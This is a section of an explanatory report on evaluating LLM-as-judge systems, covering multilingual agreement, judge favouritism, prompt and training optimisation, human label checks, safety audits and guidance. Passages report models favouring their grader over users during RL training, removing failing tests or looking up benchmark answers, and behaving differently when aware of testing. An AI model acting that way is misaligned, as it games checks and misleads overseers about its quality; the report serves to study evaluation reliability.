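Some specialist work has no single correct answer to check against. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests whether a model can give a user helpful instructions for long scientific tasks. Experts write the grading guidance, and the scoring can then run automatically. Measuring how much the model helps people do the task would be a more direct test, but it is slow and expensive. The automatic score can show that the instructions match what experts asked for, but not that a person could follow them.

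### Languages other than English

Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of replies in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotator 68.8% of the time, averaged over the languages. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66.0%, and none of the other eleven judges beat that baseline.

Raw agreement is a poor measure here because many of the pairs were ties. On macro-F1, which weights the three verdicts equally, Gemini scored 49.4%, while always choosing the most common label would score only 28.3%. The judges picked up some information about the replies, but not nearly enough to replace the annotators.

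The evidence on any single language is limited. Outside English, the replies came from only 19 or 20 instructions per language, and the dataset has one human label for each pair and criterion. If a judge does badly in Hindi, it could be because the judge is weak in Hindi or because the annotator was unusual.

A team can't make up for this by reading the critiques. The judges in the study often wrote critiques that supported their verdicts even when the annotators disagreed. If the shop starts answering customers in Spanish, it needs Spanish-speaking employees to label some of the Spanish answers, because its figures for English may not apply to them.

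### Errors that favour one system

As when comparing prompts, a judge can still rank two assistants correctly if it is equally strict with both, but it may not if it treats them differently.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from UK AISI, propose statistical models that assess the judge at the same time as the systems it grades. A simple model of this kind is

score = overall average + system effect + grader effect + (system × grader) effect

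The grader effect captures how lenient a judge is with everyone, and the last term captures favouritism. Suppose people give assistants A and B average scores of 6 and 7. A judge that gives them 7 and 8 is one point too lenient with both, so B keeps its lead. Another judge that gives them 8 and 7 is just as lenient on average, but it favours A and reverses the ranking. Without human scores for both assistants, the shop could see that the judges disagree about which assistant is better, but not which judge is right.

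LLM judges can favour a whole type of system. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM judges significantly favour search results ranked by a language model. If a company uses an LLM judge to compare its older ranking program with a language model, the language model has an unfair advantage.

Related models can have a similar advantage. Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge's preference for replies from its own model family with the preferences of annotators and unrelated judges. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference, mainly on overall quality and naturalness, the study's vaguest criteria, which leave the judge more room to reward a familiar style. Roytburg and colleagues found that most apparent self-preference disappears on questions the judge gets wrong, but they used different material and a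 different control, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Optimising a system against the judge

Many uses of a judge involve no optimisation. If the shop counts errors once a month and nobody's work depends on the figure, nothing pushes the employees or the assistant to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

But even choosing between prompts by the judge's verdicts can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose the shop writes 20 equally good prompts and tries each on a separate random sample of 1,000 questions. The judge flags 7.25% of answers on average, with a standard error of 0.82 percentage points for each prompt. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will typically have a flag rate of about 5.7%, roughly 1.5 points below the average. Testing the winner on a fresh sample removes this chance advantage, but not an advantage that comes from the judge's biases.

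Training applies much more pressure, because the model changes in whatever way raises its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied copies of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They led each copy to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run were more inclined to do what the grader wanted.

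This evidence comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in other models. It does undermine the assumption that a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns the quality the judge is supposed to measure. If the shop trained its assistant this way, the assistant might learn what passes the judge, even where that differs from what customers need. The team would need human labels to see the difference, as with prompts optimised against a judge.

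Models can also raise their scores without doing the task. The Network gives examples such as looking up benchmark answers online and removing failing tests, and suggests cutting off internet access and scanning transcripts for cheating. Judges can also be manipulated by the text they grade.

### Repeating the human checks

Human labels can make a judge's estimates much more accurate. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction that estimates how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects feedback. With five human-labelled datasets, the correction reduced the largest error in the estimated quality of the feedback to 1.2%, about half that of the best jury of 14 models.

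The main objection to repeating the checks is that labels are expensive. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of randomly sampled labels needed.

Chrome for Developers suggests having a language model draft the labels and explanations, so that the experts only correct them. This is faster, but it can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose the drafts come from the shop's own judge, and busy employees correct only half of its mistakes. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be about 94% instead of 80%, and its specificity about 97% instead of 95%. The measured error rate would also be about 5% instead of 3%, because many of the judge's false alarms would be labeled as errors.

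Chrome for Developers also suggests a safer way to save time, which is to have a second expert check a small part of the first expert's work. The shop could use drafts for examples in the judge's prompt, where speed matters more, and have employees label a separate set without seeing any verdict.

### Judges in safety tests

Harmful outputs are often rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than in the shop's returns test. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 will flag about eleven times as many answers as are actually harmful, and only 8% of its flags will be correct.

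Suitable test material is hard to find. Mikhailov and colleagues asked annotators which of two replies was less harmful, and the answer was a tie for 94.6% of the pairs. A program that always answered "tie" would have a macro-F1 of 39.4% on this criterion. Only four of the twelve judges did better, and the best reached 46.1%. Most of the requests were harmless, so the test measures whether judges see differences that people don't more than whether they would miss a dangerous answer. To measure how often judges miss dangerous answers, a team needs a set with enough harmful answers, labelled by people who agree on what counts as harmful.

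The judge's task is harder in alignment audits. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has one model hold simulated conversations with the model under test, often over many turns and with pretend tools. A judge then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Researchers can read the transcripts with the worst scores and decide for themselves, so Petri can be useful as a search tool even if some of its scores are wrong. Using the average scores to claim that one model is more honest than another requires much more, including evidence that the judge is equally strict with both.

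Apollo Research (2026) tested how judges score the severity of failures in 2,904 agent transcripts. The researchers had inserted the failures into coding sessions, so they knew what each judge should find. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus were more conservative. If a company sends every transcript above a certain severity to a person, switching between these judges could change how many transcripts are sent, even if the agents behave as before.

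Extra reasoning substantially improved the smaller judges in Apollo's test but left the leading ones almost unchanged, possibly because the required output already included a long, structured explanation. Averaging scores from different judges worked better than running one judge repeatedly, which fits the earlier evidence that repeated runs share most of their errors.

A correct verdict can still mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. The Network advises evaluators to report any sign of this, and adds that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's won't reveal the problem, because both see the same transcript.

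### What official and industry guidance recommends

The official documents agree that a judge needs its own test. UK AISI says evaluators must assess a judge's reliability for the specific task before relying on it. The Network recommends checking judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, keeping the judges' logs, and continuing periodic human review. It also suggests using prediction-powered inference and comparing several judges or rubrics. It sets no minimum level of agreement, so each team must decide what level is enough for its purpose.

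The Network's document builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST says automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organisations may also find it hardest to pay for human labels.

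For tuning a test, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust the settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. A team could divide its human labels the same way when it adjusts a judge's prompt, but with the 30 to 50 labels that Chrome for Developers recommends, only 6 to 15 answers would remain for the final check. The Network notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage.

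Google's October 2026 method is more specific to judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts. Teams run the judge repeatedly on the same output to see whether its scores are stable. They measure how often its verdicts agree with experts', correcting for chance agreement. They also use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two models grade the same output.

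The advice on chance correction is sound, but the evidence for the rest is mixed. Google treats large swings in repeated scores as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, yet Ayyagari found that a hosted model's verdicts can change even when the request stays the same. Judging each criterion in a separate call halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay study. But in Mikhailov and colleagues' test, separating the criteria lowered every judge's macro-F1 when the judges also had to explain their verdicts, and made little difference on average when they didn't. A team should try judging the criteria both together and separately on its own labelled answers.

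Google also suggests that comparing two judge models can help a team notice when its evaluations get worse, without immediate human review. The comparison can reveal a change in one judge, but not a mistake both judges share.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, RAND researchers Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool for testing judges. It checks whether verdicts stay the same after edits that preserve an answer's meaning and whether the judge detects edits that change it. They also note that a simple judge with a rubric has matched or outperformed more complex methods in several fields.

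### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

A team can accept a judge's more certain verdicts without checking them and send the rest to a person or a better judge. This works only if the judge's mistakes are concentrated among its uncertain verdicts.

Li and colleagues tested such a system with JEV and GPT-6. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders. The system accepted JEV's verdict if JEV's average confidence was above a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise sent the pair to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, it sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

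The saving depends on how hard the material is. On two new sets of questions with checkable answers, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

Choosing the threshold takes labelled examples. With about 100 of them, picking the threshold that looked best gave a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. The risk fell to about 5% when Li and colleagues allowed for sampling error by using the lower end of a confidence interval.

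JEV makes some mistakes with high confidence, and this system never sends those to GPT-6. JEV was at least 90% confident on 3,744 items and judged 94.7% of them correctly, compared with 94.4% for GPT-6. Sending those items to GPT-6 would not have improved accuracy, but about 200 of JEV's verdicts were still wrong. JEV's confidence was also a less reliable sign of correctness when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one.

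Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for risky verdicts in a jury, including unanimous ones. Their method needs no human labels. It uses three warning signs: the jury as a whole is unsure, individual judges depart from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, or verdicts change when the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric does. The method converts each sign into a percentile, z, and combines them:

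risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Suppose an item is at the 50th percentile for uncertainty, the 60th for departures and the 90th for sensitivity to changes. Its risk is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 0.73. Averaging the three percentiles would give 0.67, so the formula gives extra weight to a single strong warning.

The table compares the jury's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half that the method rated safest. The last column shows the best result from four simpler measures of uncertainty.

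| Test | All items | Safest half | Safest half, best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval (invented content) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² (comparing answers) | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

If people reviewed the other half of the MMLU items without mistakes, the overall error rate would fall to about 3%. Reviewing a random half would leave it at 11.5%. For Chatbot Arena, the figures would be about 10% and 17%. These are best cases, because Ba and colleagues don't report a trial with human reviewers. In Chatbot Arena, an "error" may also just reflect one visitor's unusual taste.

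The simpler measures did nearly as well on most of the tests, so the shop could begin with the judge's own probabilities. Its judge flags 725 of 10,000 answers and misses 60 errors among the other 9,275. Suppose the least certain 5% of those passed answers, 464 of them, contain half of the missed errors. An employee who reads them along with the flagged answers would find 270 of the 300 errors. Reading 464 passed answers at random would find only about three of the missed errors.

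The employee should also read a small random sample of the answers that the judge passed confidently. Otherwise, the shop couldn't find out that the judge was confidently wrong about something new, such as a change to the returns policy that nobody had added to the judge's prompt.
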